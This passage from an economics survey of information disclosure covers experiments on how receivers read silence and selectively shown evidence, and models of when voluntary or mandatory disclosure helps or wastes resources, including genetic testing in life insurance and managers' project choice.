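| Share of 2s disclosed | 25% | 41% |
| Share of 3s disclosed | 71% | 85% |
| Share of 4s disclosed | 91% | 98% |
| Share of 5s disclosed | 97% | 98% |
| Average number behind a blank | 1.85 | 1.62 |
| Average guess after a blank | 2.29 | 2.23 |

With one sender, receivers overestimated hidden numbers by 0.44 on average. This error was modest, but it was enough to make hiding a 2 worthwhile, because receivers guessed 2.29 when they saw a blank. Three quarters of senders with a 2 hid it. Senders had expected a guess of 2.21, so most of those who stayed silent were responding sensibly to their audience. Those who hid a 3 made a mistake, because revealing it would have led to a higher guess.

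The payoff formula also shows how many points receivers lost when senders stayed silent. A receiver who sees the number earns 110 points. Given the numbers that senders hid, the best response to a blank was to guess 2, which would have earned about 96 points on average. A naive guess of 3 would have earned about 79. Even a receiver who responds to silence in the best way therefore loses about 14 points, because other receivers' generous guesses make hiding worthwhile for senders. The experiment cannot show whether society loses as well. When a sender shows a 1, the sender gets −29 points and the receiver gets 110, while a blank followed by a guess of 2 gives them 17 and 90, a higher total. That result comes from the formula the researchers chose for paying participants and has no counterpart in a real market.

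Sheth also asked receivers how often they thought senders disclosed each number. Receivers underestimated disclosure of the middle numbers, and Sheth attributes their naivety to such misjudgements. Yet their stated beliefs implied an average of 1.99 for undisclosed numbers, only 0.13 too high. Most of the error in their guesses seems to have arisen because the guesses didn't match their own beliefs about senders.

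Benndorf, Kübler and Normann find that unraveling is incomplete across a growing set of experiments, and that some players conceal their information even when it is not the worst. They consider whether limited depth of reasoning is responsible. In the number game, a receiver who does not think about the sender guesses 3. A receiver who takes one step of reasoning expects senders to hide 1s, 2s and 3s, and guesses 2. A second step is to expect senders to hide only 1s and 2s, which leads to a guess of 1.5, and a third step leads to 1. An average guess of 2.29 would fit a mixture of receivers who take zero, one or two steps.

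### Evidence picked from a larger supply

In the number game, a sender has one fact to show or hide. A firm with fifty customer reviews can print many of them and still mislead by choosing which ones. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) compares the two problems in one experiment with 414 students in New York.

An urn is red or yellow with equal probability. In a red urn, 45% of the balls carry the letter A, 25% B, 20% C and 10% D, and in a yellow urn these shares are reversed. The sender sees the urn's colour and the letters on one or more balls drawn from it, and may show some of these balls to the receiver. The receiver then states the probability that the urn is red, and the sender earns more the higher this is. The six treatments varied how many balls the sender could show (one or three) and how many were drawn (the same number, ten or fifty).

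When the sender draws one ball, an A makes red 82% likely, since 45 / (45 + 10) = 0.82. A sender who picks the best of ten balls can show an A from almost every red urn but also from 65% of yellow ones, so the probability falls to about 60%. With fifty balls, nearly every sender has an A to show, so seeing one should leave the receiver's estimate close to 50%. On average, receivers who saw an A put the chance of red at 82% with one ball and 64% with fifty. They understood that the sender was choosing which ball to show but did not adjust enough. Some of their remaining optimism was justified, because not every sender with a yellow urn was willing to show an A.

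Silence was common only when senders could show every ball they had drawn. Those senders showed about two thirds of their balls, while senders with ten or fifty balls used at least 95% of the places available. Farina and colleagues compared receivers' answers with the best possible answers, given how senders in that treatment behaved. After a blank, receivers' answers were too high by 10 percentage points in the one-ball game and 15 in the three-ball game. After a full message selected from a larger supply, they were too high by 5 to 12 points. The two errors were similar in size, but selection caused more error overall because receivers faced it in nearly every round. Assuming that some receivers take whatever they see, or don't see, at face value can explain both errors.

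Senders also departed from the theory by revealing more than it predicts, whereas senders in disclosure experiments usually reveal less. When they could show one ball out of fifty, a receiver who read their choices perfectly could have given answers with a correlation of 0.38 with the urn's colour, compared with the 0.06 the theory predicts. Farina and colleagues trace this to a minority they call deception-averse, who show their best letters when the urn is red but refuse to when it is yellow. In the treatment with three balls out of fifty, they made up 17% of senders and earned 51 points a round, against 65 for those who always showed their best letters. Receivers missed much of this honesty, and their actual answers in the one-of-fifty treatment had a correlation of only 0.23 with the colour.

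This minority also weakens the case for compulsory disclosure in the game. Requiring senders to fill every available place would change almost nothing with ten or fifty balls, because senders already do so. In the one-ball game, it would stop senders from hiding a D, but it would also force a deception-averse sender with a yellow urn to show a misleading A. When Farina and colleagues simulated the rule, the correlation between colour and answer stayed at 0.32 if receivers kept reading each letter as before, and rose to 0.34 if the rule helped them read the letters correctly on average. Letting senders show more evidence made a much larger difference. In the actual data with ten balls drawn, the correlation was 0.26 when senders could show one ball and 0.62 when they could show three.

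Vague statements raise the same difficulty for a receiver. In *Communication with Evidence in the Lab*, Hagenbach and Perez-Richet let senders make partial disclosures in games that differed in which types wanted to pass for which others. Senders whose interests matched the receiver's disclosed fully, and the rest were vague. Receivers did better when these incentives did not form a loop, such as type A wanting to pass for B and B for A, while senders did better with a loop. This fits the theory of worst-case types.

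People seem to find it harder to draw conclusions from an omission when the sender has disclosed something else. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment in which senders had either one or two attributes to disclose. Senders with two revealed more unfavourable information because they expected receivers to judge omissions more harshly, particularly if they disclosed only one attribute. Receivers were no harsher, but they still benefited from the extra disclosure. Senders who learned that they had overestimated receivers' scepticism would have less reason to be so open.

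Koch, Penczynski and Zhang (2025) report a more encouraging result in *Adaptive Skepticism in the Face of Uncertainty*. They made buyers unsure how much verifiable information the seller had to choose from. Buyers adapted well and, if anything, became more sceptical. Koch and colleagues suggest that people may be naive less often when features of the real situation prompt them to look closely.

### Whether experience teaches the inference

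Some evidence suggests that people learn what silence means if they meet it often enough. Sheth cites a 1989 auction experiment by Forsythe and others in which buyers came to assume the worst during the session. In Sheth's own experiment, the average guess after a blank fell by 0.017 a round, or about half a point over thirty rounds, even though nobody told receivers which numbers they had missed. But senders disclosed more in later rounds, so the right guess was probably falling too.

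The urn experiment is a harder test of the reply because its feedback was complete. After every round, both players saw the colour of the urn, all the balls the sender could have shown, the message, the guess and the payoffs. Receivers grew more sceptical in many treatments, but experience only reduced the mistake and did not remove it, at least over an hour or so. Farina and colleagues used only the last fifteen of the thirty rounds for their main results, so the errors of 10 and 15 points after silence came from people who had already seen what senders hid in fifteen earlier rounds.

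Outside the laboratory, people have more time but usually get worse feedback. Someone who eats at a restaurant that doesn't post its hygiene grade will rarely find out what the grade was. If the meal does no harm, they may even wrongly conclude that a missing grade is no cause for concern.

### Whether rivalry can replace scepticism

Sellers might disclose even if buyers were not sceptical, because silence could lose them customers to a rival. In Sheth's treatment with two senders, the receiver guessed both numbers and then named a preferred sender. Only one sender earned a payoff, and the preferred sender had a 75% chance of being that one. Disclosure rose, mostly among senders with a 2 or a 3, and receivers earned more than they did with one sender. The receivers' gain remained, with weaker statistical support (p = 0.054), when Sheth removed the benefit of choosing between senders.

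Rivalry between senders did not make receivers better at interpreting a blank. Their average guess hardly moved while the average hidden number fell, so their error grew from 0.44 to 0.62. Sheth had expected the omission to stand out when receivers saw one sender's number beside another's blank, but their guesses were no different when both senders were silent. Receivers' choice of partner was what pressured senders to disclose. When one sender showed a 2 or more and the other sent a blank, at least 92% of the time receivers chose the sender who had disclosed.

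The experiment's design partly explains that preference. Receivers earned points for accuracy, so a known 2 was worth more to them than an unknown number. A shopper wants quality, and one who expects a silent seller's product to be a 2.23 would choose it over a product disclosed as a 2. Competition would then push sellers with good products to disclose, as they mostly do anyway, but a seller with a 2 would do better by staying silent.

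Penczynski, Koch and Zhang (2025), in *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, had buyers bid for what sellers offered. Competition again increased disclosure, but it also made buyers more naive, which cancelled the welfare benefit. Describing a situation as competitive changed how buyers behaved even when nothing else differed. Penczynski and colleagues compare this to drivers who take more risks once they have seat belts. Buyers seem to regard a competitive market as safe and stop asking what a seller has left out, which gives firms a reason to make their markets look more competitive than they are.

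*Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers* (Ispano and Schwardmann, 2016) models firms that compete on price for customers, some of whom are too trusting when a firm says nothing about quality. In their model, neither competition nor the presence of sophisticated customers necessarily protects the trusting ones, and firms can exploit them precisely when many other customers are sophisticated. A campaign that teaches some people to be sceptical can therefore encourage firms to exploit the rest, and can lower social welfare.

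## Private and social gains from revealing information

Sellers decide whether to disclose by comparing the cost of proof with the rise in their own price. Society may gain much less, because some or all of that rise can come at other people's expense. In Hirshleifer's example, advance news that was worthless to the community as a whole would be worth a great deal to any member who was the only one to hear it.

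### What one person gains from knowing first

In Hirshleifer's numerical example, everyone has 100 units of corn now. Next year, each person will have 200 units if conditions are good, which has a probability of 0.6, or 80 if conditions are bad. People can trade claims to next year's corn that pay out only in a good year or only in a bad one. A claim to one unit costs 0.3 units of today's corn if it pays out in a good year and 0.5 if it pays out in a bad year, when corn is scarcer.

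Suppose one woman secretly learns that the year will be good. She can sell her claim to 80 units of bad-year corn for 40 units of today's corn, then trade those 40 units for 133 more units of good-year corn. She then has 333 units next year instead of 200, and all the extra corn comes from the people who traded with her. If everyone had heard the news, nobody would have bought her bad-year claim, and each person would have had 200 units, the same as without the news.

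She can do better by putting all her wealth into good-year claims and then announcing what she knows, which raises their price from 0.3 to 0.5. Someone with private information may therefore want to publicise it, but only after trading on it.

Hirshleifer then adds production. Each person can give up one unit of today's corn to grow 2.5 extra units in either a good year or a bad year, but not both. Without news, everyone prepares for a bad year because bad-year corn sells for more. If they all learn that the year will be good, they switch, and the community has more to eat. But a person who alone knows this still prepares for a bad year, because she earns more by selling claims to that corn at the old price, even though she knows they will be worthless. Telling everyone which kind of year is coming raises each person's expected corn next year from 153 to 154.5 units, while telling only one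 person raises hers to 283.5.

People who disagree may even join to pay for information that costs more than it is worth to society. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to run, although knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. An owner who is sure of winning $90 in bets would not pay for the race alone, but several equally confident owners would share the cost.

These examples concern foreknowledge, Hirshleifer's term for early news of something that everyone will eventually see. He contrasts it with discovery, which uncovers a fact that would otherwise stay hidden, such as whether a new alloy is possible. A seller's proof of quality is often close to foreknowledge, since buyers will learn the quality when they use the product. Discoveries can be far more useful, but they also move prices. Eli Whitney, who failed to enforce his patent on the cotton gin, could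 have speculated on cotton land instead. Hirshleifer concluded that profits from such speculation might reward inventors too much or too little, because the profits have no fixed relation to the invention's usefulness.

### Paying to stand out from other sellers

Proof of quality can also redistribute money without creating any value. In the earlier market, quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, proof costs 0.1, and sellers with quality above 0.2 disclose. Four fifths of sellers pay for proof, so the market spends an average of 0.08 per seller. Without proof, every product would still sell, at an average price of 0.5. If buyers can use the information only to adjust what they pay, society gains nothing from this spending.

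Sellers spend this money because each one ignores how disclosing lowers the price that silent sellers receive, including those who stay silent for privacy. Half of the sellers who disclose would have been better off if nobody had. For example, the seller of a product worth 0.5 keeps 0.4 after paying for proof, but would have received 0.5 if nobody disclosed. Because others do disclose, staying silent would bring the seller only 0.1.

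Jovanovic proposed that the government subsidise sales without disclosure. If silent sellers receive a subsidy s on top of the price, the seller at the threshold is indifferent when

t − 0.1 = t/2 + s, so t = 0.2 + 2s.

A subsidy of 0.1 raises the threshold to 0.4 and cuts spending on proof to 0.06 per seller. A subsidy of 0.4 ends disclosure. In this model the subsidy is not a social cost, because it only moves money from taxpayers to sellers. But real taxes are costly to collect and distort people's choices. The government would have to raise 0.4 per seller to save 0.08, so the full subsidy is worthwhile only if each unit of tax revenue causes less than 0.2 of waste.

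Jovanovic found no support for mandatory disclosure, but he warned that his results seem to depend on special features of the model, particularly the assumption that sellers cannot lie. *Regulating Product Communication* studies competing firms that may be fined for making false claims about quality. Without fines, firms signal quality partly through their prices, which distorts what people buy. Higher fines reduce that distortion but can also lead firms to compete by disclosing too much. In this model, low fines are always worse than none, and high fines improve welfare only if truthful disclosure is fairly cheap.

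### When buyers can act on the information

The conclusion can change if the information helps someone avoid a bad investment. Suppose each seller owns an undeveloped mine. The mine yields an amount equal to its quality, again between 0 and 1, but only if the buyer first pays a fixed amount to open it. Buyers compete for mines and decide whether to open them after seeing any proof of quality. Proof still costs 0.1.

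| Cost of opening a mine | Total surplus per seller if nobody discloses | Total surplus per seller with voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.420 |
| 0.2 | 0.300 | 0.245 |
| 0.4 | 0.100 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.080 |

If opening a mine costs nothing, the market is the same as before and disclosure wastes 0.08. If it costs 0.5, opening mines blindly produces no net gain on average. With voluntary disclosure, owners of mines worth more than 0.6 pay for proof, and buyers open only those mines. These make up 40% of all mines and are worth 0.8 on average. After subtracting 0.5 for opening and 0.1 for proof, each produces a net gain of 0.2, which averages 0.08 across all sellers. Disclosure becomes better than silence once opening a mine costs more than about 0.35.

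When mines cost 0.5 to open, the market produces exactly the right amount of disclosure. Buyers pay nothing for an unproven mine, so an owner who discloses cannot lower that price. The owner also receives the whole value of opening the mine, so the private gain from disclosure equals the social gain. Jovanovic's conclusion that markets disclose too much even when the information has some social value therefore does not hold for these mines.

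### News that destroys insurance

Disclosure can do harm even when it is free. Suppose one of two people will have 100 and the other nothing, with each equally likely to be the lucky one. Both are risk-averse, and their utility is the square root of what they have. If they agree to share before either knows the outcome, each gets 50, for a utility of √50, or about 7.07. If the lucky one can prove it before they make an agreement, that person keeps everything, because a utility of 10 is better than 7.07. The other person gets nothing. Expected utility is then

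½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5.

The total is still 100, so no money is lost. But a utility of 5 is equivalent to having 25 for certain, so the prospect of early proof is as bad for each person as losing half of a guaranteed 50. Making disclosure voluntary doesn't help, since the lucky person wants to disclose and silence reveals the other's position. The harm depends on timing, because news that arrives after they sign a binding agreement doesn't affect the sharing. Hirshleifer found that a risk-averse community without production would, for the same reason, pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until trading was over.

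Genetic tests create this problem in life insurance. Suppose half of a group has a 1% chance of dying during a policy that pays $100,000, and the other half has a 3% chance. If nobody knows which half anyone is in, an insurer that breaks even charges everyone $2,000. If insurers see test results, they charge $1,000 or $3,000. The average premium is unchanged, but everyone who takes the test uninsured risks having to pay $3,000, a risk they could have avoided by buying insurance first. Banning insurers from demanding results would not remove this risk if people could still volunteer them, because low-risk people would show theirs and insurers would charge everyone else $3,000.

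In April 2026, Australia's parliament banned life insurers from using genetic test results, and the law took effect on 8 October. Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026) reports that it is now an offence for life insurers to seek or use protected genetic information when they assess applicants. According to Progress Educational Trust's *Australia bans life insurance providers from using genetic data to restrict coverage* (2026), they also may not consider whether applicants or their relatives have had a genetic test or been advised to have one. Insurers can still use diagnosed conditions and symptoms, so the law protects people only from the consequences of a predicted illness. California's governor has signed a law with a similar aim, AB 1798, according to the ALS Association's *Governor Newsom Signs Landmark Genetic Privacy Act, Protecting Californians from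 Insurance Discrimination* (2026).

A ban also has a drawback if people know their results and insurers can't use them. Hoy and Polborn (1998) found in *The Value of Genetic Information in the Life Insurance Market* that people have an incentive to learn their risk when insurers can't observe whether they have, and that the availability of tests then affects the premium. In the example above, high-risk people might buy two policies each while low-risk people buy one. The average cost of a policy would rise to about $2,333, and some low-risk people might decide not to insure. But the Australian Human Rights Commission argues in *New protections end genetic discrimination in life insurance* that the ban removes a strong disincentive to testing, which is a benefit if the results help people protect their health.

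Insurance against the test result could avoid both problems. Marginal Revolution's *Genetic Insurance* (2024) describes policies that cover changes in health insurance costs due to genetic information. With the premiums above, everyone could pay $1,000 for cover before being tested and receive $2,000 after a bad result. Life insurance would then cost $1,000 after a good result and $3,000 after a bad one, so everyone would pay $2,000 in total, net of the payout. Insurers could use the results without exposing anyone to risk, as long as people bought the cover before they knew anything about their genes.

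News about financial assets can cause similar harm when people use those assets to pay for goods. Andolfatto, Berentsen and Waller (2011), in *Optimal Disclosure Policy and Undue Diligence*, model an economy where sellers provide goods in return for a claim on an asset whose next payout may be high or low. Without news, sellers accept the claim at its average value. Bad news makes the claim worth less, so sellers may provide fewer goods, and good news does not always make up for this. They therefore find that secrecy is generally better, and give the example of bank regulators, who don't publish their ratings of individual banks. But if people can easily uncover the news, they will investigate if it is kept secret, and it is better to publish it. In this model, disclosure would make no difference if everyone could be trusted to keep their promises.

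### A duty to disclose bad news

A duty to disclose only bad news can reduce the total amount firms spend on proof, which benefits society if that proof is wasteful. Xue (2019) shows this in chapters of *Essays on mandatory disclosure and enforcement* based on joint work with Jeremy Bertomeu and Igor Vaysman. When firms with very bad news have to disclose it, the remaining silent firms are better on average. Buyers then pay more for silent firms, so some firms with moderately good news no longer find it worthwhile to prove it.

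In their example, firms' values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and disclosure costs 1 whether it is voluntary or compulsory. Solving their equations gives these results:

| | No duty | Best duty |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that must disclose | none | values below −1.59 (5.6%) |
| Firms that choose to disclose | values above 0.48 (31.5%) | values above 0.73 (23.4%) |
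| Price of a silent firm | −0.52 | −0.27 |
| Total share that disclose | 31.5% | 28.9% |

The duty saves about 0.026 per firm, or 8% of what firms spent on disclosure without it. It works because very bad firms, though rare, greatly lower the market price of firms that stay silent. Removing them from the silent group raises that price, so a larger number of firms near the middle of the distribution stay silent instead of paying to disclose.

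With the uniform distribution, the same duty does not change the total cost of disclosure. If sellers with quality below d must disclose, the silent sellers lie between d and the threshold for voluntary disclosure, t, and receive a price of (d + t)/2. When disclosure costs 0.1, t equals d + 0.2. A duty covering the bottom tenth of sellers therefore makes another tenth, those between 0.2 and 0.3, stop disclosing, so 80% still pay to disclose. If low values are more common than high ones, the duty costs more than it saves, so the case for it depends on bad news being rare.

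The model assumes that the regulator can enforce the duty perfectly but can't prohibit voluntary disclosure, since firms could find other ways to get good news out. It also assumes that disclosure uses up real resources. If a firm's only cost were profit lost to a domestic rival, the rival's gain would offset the loss and full disclosure would be best. Xue also allows for the cost of checking that silent firms have nothing they are required to report. Some duty to disclose is still worthwhile if this cost is very small for a narrow duty and grows slowly as the duty expands.

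The disclosure duty becomes more valuable when firms can close instead of selling. Without the duty, firms that have negative value and should shut down may stay silent and sell at the same price as better firms. Under the duty, their owners would rather close than pay to disclose that value. If disclosure is expensive enough, every firm covered by the duty closes and none pays the disclosure cost.

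Lawsuits can have a similar effect to a formal duty. In *No news is good news*, Marinovic and Varas (2016) model a firm whose value changes over time and which risks litigation if it hides bad news. This risk leads the firm to disclose less good news, because investors have less reason to be suspicious of silence. They conclude that stricter liability can be efficient, particularly when disclosure would give away commercially sensitive information.

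### Why sellers may disclose too little

Jovanovic's result belongs to a group of models in which each buyer purchases one unit and all buyers value it equally, so the amount sold is the same with or without disclosure. Celik (2014), in *A More General Framework to Analyze Whether Voluntary Disclosure is Insufficient*, considers a single seller whose customer buys more when quality seems higher. Disclosure therefore affects how much the customer consumes, and the seller ignores the customer's share of the benefit.

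Celik finds that sellers never disclose too little if all qualities are equally likely and even the worst product is worth making. Suppose quality ranges from 0 to 1, and the customer would pay 1 plus the quality for the first unit and 1 less for each additional unit. Production is free, and proving quality costs 0.05. The seller then discloses any quality above 0.18, but total surplus would be highest if it disclosed only qualities above 0.73.

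Sellers may disclose too little if some products are worthless to customers, because customers may then refuse to buy anything unproven. Suppose customers who know a product is good would buy 12 − p units at a price of p, and production is free. The seller would charge 6, sell 6 units and earn 36, while customers would gain 18. If proof costs 45, the seller stays silent and sells nothing, even though disclosure would have created benefits worth 54. Unlike the owners of the mines, this seller pays the whole cost of proof but receives only two thirds of the benefit. Celik finds that disclosure can also be too low when customers think the worst quality is especially likely.

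Sellers may also have reasons to hide information that costs nothing to prove, as with the sweet and dry cider. Hotz and Xiao reach a related result for competing firms. In some markets, better-informed customers respond more strongly to price differences, so disclosure starts a price war. Even a firm with a high-quality product may then prefer not to reveal its quality.

Disclosure may also be too low because buyers are not sceptical enough, an argument with experimental support. Suppose that opening a mine costs 0.4 and all buyers assume an unproven mine is of average quality, 0.5, so they pay 0.1 for it and open it. Only owners of mines worth more than 0.6 disclose, so buyers spend 0.4 to open each undisclosed mine, and these mines yield 0.3 on average. Total surplus is 0.06 per seller, compared with 0.125 when buyers are sceptical. A duty to disclose qualities below 0.3 would prevent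 the worst of these investments and raise the surplus to 0.105, even after the cost of the extra proof. Values are uniformly distributed here too, but the duty is worthwhile because it prevents buyers' mistakes.

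## How the freedom to withhold affects testing and risk-taking

A duty to disclose covers only what a seller knows, and sellers can often choose how much to find out. Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, studied that choice when testing costs nothing. They found that sellers may test and reveal more when they can hide the results than when they must disclose them.

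In the earlier example, the product is equally likely to be worth 100 or 40 to competing buyers. Now the seller doesn't yet know which, and buyers can't see whether she has tested it. Under an enforced duty to disclose, buyers who hear nothing conclude that she has no result and pay 70. Testing would bring her 100 or 40, which also averages 70, so a seller who dislikes risk avoids the test. Without the duty, a silent seller could be hiding a bad result. If buyers still paid 70 when she disclosed nothing, she would test in secret, reveal a result of 100 and hide a result of 40. Buyers expect this and pay only 40 when she discloses nothing. She therefore tests and gets either 100 or 40, a risk she could avoid under the duty.

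Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, point out that under Matthews and Postlewaite's assumptions, the additional information can leave consumers worse off.

### When testing costs money

If the test costs 10, a seller who is indifferent to risk would never run it under a duty to disclose the result, since it doesn't raise her average price. Without the duty, she always runs it. Even if buyers paid 70 when she disclosed nothing, she would gain 30 half of the time by proving a value of 100. That is an average gain of 15, more than the test costs. The 10 is wasted if the result only changes the price.

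If the test costs 20, whether sellers take it depends on what buyers expect. If buyers think nobody tests, they pay 70 when a seller stays silent, and the test isn't worth its cost. If they think everyone tests, they pay only 40 for silence, so an untested seller gets 30 less on average than a tested one, which is more than the test costs. Pavan and Tirole (2023), in *Exposure to the Unexpected, Duty of Disclosure, and Contract Design*, call this tendency to gather as much information as others expect "expectation conformity". Their model links it to excessive spending on information and to the case for disclosure laws.

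The test result is useful if, as in the earlier version of this example, the product is worth 60 to a seller who keeps it. Preventing the wasteful sale is then worth 10 on average. A seller with a duty to disclose gains the same amount by testing, but without the duty she would pay 12 for the test. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that sellers should have a duty to disclose.

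However, buyers may need the freedom to stay silent. Suppose a mining company can survey a farm for 5, with a one in ten chance of finding ore worth 100. If nobody else would have found the ore, the survey is worth 10 to society on average. But if the company has to tell the farmer what it found, he can raise his price by 100, and the company has no reason to survey.

Shavell's result for sellers assumes that buyers and sellers know equally little before the test. In *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) found that a duty to disclose no longer leads to the first-best outcome if sellers start out knowing more than buyers. They also identify conditions under which voluntary disclosure is the better rule.

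### Product risks

Shavell's sellers also capture the whole benefit of a sale. Polinsky and Shavell instead study firms that have no rivals but charge all customers the same price, so some customers keep part of the benefit. A duty to disclose can then lead to too little testing.

In two of their examples, a product does harm equivalent to either 4 or 6. Leaving the harm aside, 90% of customers value the product at 5 and the rest value it at 7. Production is free. Learning the harm costs 0.2 for half of the firms and 1 for the others. The examples differ only in how often the harm is 4.

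| | Harm is low in 80% of cases | Harm is low in 25% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that test under a duty | half | none |
| Firms that test without a duty | half | half |
| Total surplus under a duty | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Total surplus without a duty | 0.70 | 0.163 |

When harm is usually low, the same firms test whether they must disclose the results or may withhold them. A duty to disclose produces more surplus because it stops customers who value the product at 5 from buying it when it causes harm of 6. But surplus would be higher still, at 0.80, if nobody tested, because testing costs at least 0.2 and the information is worth only 0.18.

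When harm is usually high, the information is worth 0.225 to society, so firms that can get it for 0.2 should do so. But a firm that proves low harm charges 1 to sell to everyone, although some customers would have paid 3. Under a duty to disclose results, testing therefore adds only 0.175 to profits, and no firm tests. The freedom to hide results raises this gain to 0.218. Half of the increase comes from hiding bad results, and half comes from lower profits for untested firms, because customers suspect them of hiding something. Firms that can test at a cost of 0.2 then do so, which achieves the first best.

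Polinsky and Shavell (2012) reach the same general conclusion in the published version. Voluntary disclosure is better if the additional good news is worth more than the bad news firms hide and the extra tests are not too expensive.

The choice of rule makes no difference in their model if firms must compensate customers for all harm, whether or not the firm was careless. Customers then have no reason to worry about the risk, so firms have no reason to hide it. If customers can protect themselves, for example by taking a drug with food, firms would even volunteer bad news so that customers take care.

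The argument for a duty to disclose also requires that the state can sometimes find out what a firm knew. If firms could safely test in secret and hide the results, customers would have no reason to take a firm's silence to mean that it knew nothing.

Sellers may also be able to choose which test to run. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) find that sellers choose the test and disclosure policy that minimize the product's expected value when no result is disclosed. A seller wants the test that earns the most when she shows the result, and if prices are right on average, raising the price buyers pay after seeing a result lowers the price they pay when they see none. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market. Raising the standard for a pass could improve decisions and reduce spending on tests.

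### Choosing a project that may look good

A test reveals a product's value without changing it, but if the sender also chooses what to produce, the freedom to hide failures can reduce that value. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2018) illustrates this with two projects. The safe one yields 4 for certain, while the risky one yields 0 or 6 with equal probability, for an average of 3. A manager privately chooses one. Before the outcome becomes public, she may receive proof of it, which she can show or hide. She wants investors' estimate of the outcome to be as high as possible.

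Suppose she has a 40% chance of receiving proof. If investors expect the safe project, they estimate 4 when they see nothing. A manager who secretly switches to the risky project can show a 6 and hide a 0, so the average estimate becomes

0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (½ × 6 + ½ × 4) = 4.4.

She would therefore switch, which means that investors cannot be right to expect the safe project.

If investors expect the risky project instead, they see proof of a 6 one time in five. Otherwise they see nothing and estimate 2.25, the average outcome when the manager stays silent. The manager gets 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2.25 = 3. If she switched to the safe project, investors wouldn't know, and she would get only 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2.25 = 2.95. She therefore stays with the risky project and gets 3 instead of 4.

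Investors aren't fooled, because their average estimate matches the project's average outcome. The manager loses because she can't convince them that she would resist switching projects. This is the only equilibrium if the chance of proof is at most one half. Above that, she chooses between the projects at random, and her average payoff rises steadily from 3 to 4 as the chance of proof rises from one half to one.

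Even a manager who faithfully served shareholders would face the same temptation, because those who may have to sell before the outcome is known also care about investors' estimate.

### How large the loss can be

In this example, the first-best payoff is 4/3 times the payoff in the worst equilibrium. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that this ratio can come arbitrarily close to 2 but never exceeds it, provided that no project can lose money and the manager has some chance of receiving proof.

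The proof is short if the manager cares only about investors' estimate and does not choose at random. Call the project she chooses F, the best project G, the outcome x and the estimate after silence s. With proof, she gets whichever is larger, x or s. Without it, she gets s whatever she chose. Since she prefers F,

E_F[max(x, s)] ≥ E_G[max(x, s)] ≥ E_G[x].

No outcome is negative, so max(x, s) is at most x + s, and the left side is at most E_F[x] + s. Silence never raises expectations, so s is at most E_F[x]. The average outcome of G is therefore at most twice that of F.

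The loss is largest when proof is rare and the risky project is unlikely to succeed. Suppose the risky project has a 10% chance of yielding 10 and otherwise yields nothing, while the safe one yields 1.8. If the manager has a 10% chance of having proof, there is an equilibrium in which she chooses the risky project and gets 1 on average. If she discloses nothing, investors value the project at 0.91, so the safe project's extra value would help her only when she could prove it.

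Giving the manager a stake in the real outcome improves the guarantee. If a share α of her payoff depends on that outcome and the rest on investors' estimate, she gets at least (1 + √α)/2 of the first best. A stake of one quarter guarantees three quarters of the first best. The guarantee is weaker if projects can lose money, and it disappears if the possible loss is unlimited.

### When a challenger can disclose too

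An incumbent politician often has a challenger who wants to expose failures and keep quiet about successes. If only the challenger may have proof of a policy's results, the incumbent becomes too cautious. For example, voters may expect the incumbent to choose a policy that yields 10 for certain, although another would yield 0 or 100 with equal probability. The incumbent gains nothing by switching to the second policy, because the challenger can expose a 0 and hide a 100. If the incumbent cares only about voters' estimate, this caution can reduce the policy's value to an arbitrarily small share of the first best.

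With the original two projects, the effect depends on who can reveal the outcome. The table assumes that observers expect the safe project, which yields 4, to be chosen, and that anyone who might have proof of the outcome has a 40% chance of having it.

| Who can reveal the outcome | Average estimate if the agent switches to the risky project |
|---|---|
| Agent, free to withhold | 4.4 |
| Agent, under a duty to disclose | 3.6 |
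| Agent and challenger, both free to withhold | 3.6 |
| Challenger, free to withhold | 3.2 |

Switching benefits the agent only in the first case. When the agent and challenger are equally likely to have proof, successes and failures come to light equally often, so the agent does best by choosing the project with the highest average outcome. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that equal access leads to the first best for any set of projects. In this example, switching stops benefiting the agent once the challenger's chance of having proof exceeds 20%, but some sets of projects require a higher chance.

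### What can be proved and what cannot

Projects also differ in how easy their results are to prove. One project might yield 100 for certain but never produce proof, while another yields 0 or 20 with equal probability and always produces proof. If investors expect the manager to choose the second project, they take silence to mean it yielded 0. They would then value the first project at 0 too, because she could not prove its result. A manager who cares only about investors' estimate of the project's value would therefore choose the second, even though it is worth only 10 on average.

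Ben-Porath and colleagues find a related bias when a leader can report separately on two issues. Suppose one policy has an 80% chance of success on the economy and a 20% chance in foreign affairs, while another has chances of 60% and 40%. Both produce one success on average, but the leader prefers the second. Voters are more forgiving of silence about the economy, where success is likely anyway, so proof of success in foreign affairs improves their opinion more. The leader would choose the second policy even if it were slightly worse overall.

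A firm can prove its earnings, but it can't easily prove the quality of its culture or staff training. *The Real Costs of Disclosure* (Edmans, Heinle and Huang, 2013) studies how this difference affects investment. In the model, the manager of a good firm can make an investment that raises the firm's long-run value but makes low earnings more likely. Bad firms always have low earnings.

Suppose good and bad firms are equally common, and a bad firm is worth 40 and a good one 100. Full investment adds 20 to a good firm's value but guarantees low earnings. The manager cares equally about the current share price and the firm's eventual value, and an outside shareholder always has to trade against a speculator who knows the firm's quality. By the equations of Edmans and colleagues, the manager makes only a third of the full investment if the firm always publishes its earnings. If it publishes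 them half of the time, whether or not they are good, she invests fully. She would also invest fully if the firm published nothing or could prove its eventual value, so the underinvestment comes from always publishing earnings without being able to prove eventual value.

A promise to publish less would not lead a manager to invest more. A manager with high earnings would publish them anyway, so investors would take silence as a sign of low earnings. The manager would expect this and invest as little as if publication were certain. Edmans and colleagues therefore argue that a government could increase a firm's value by limiting disclosure.

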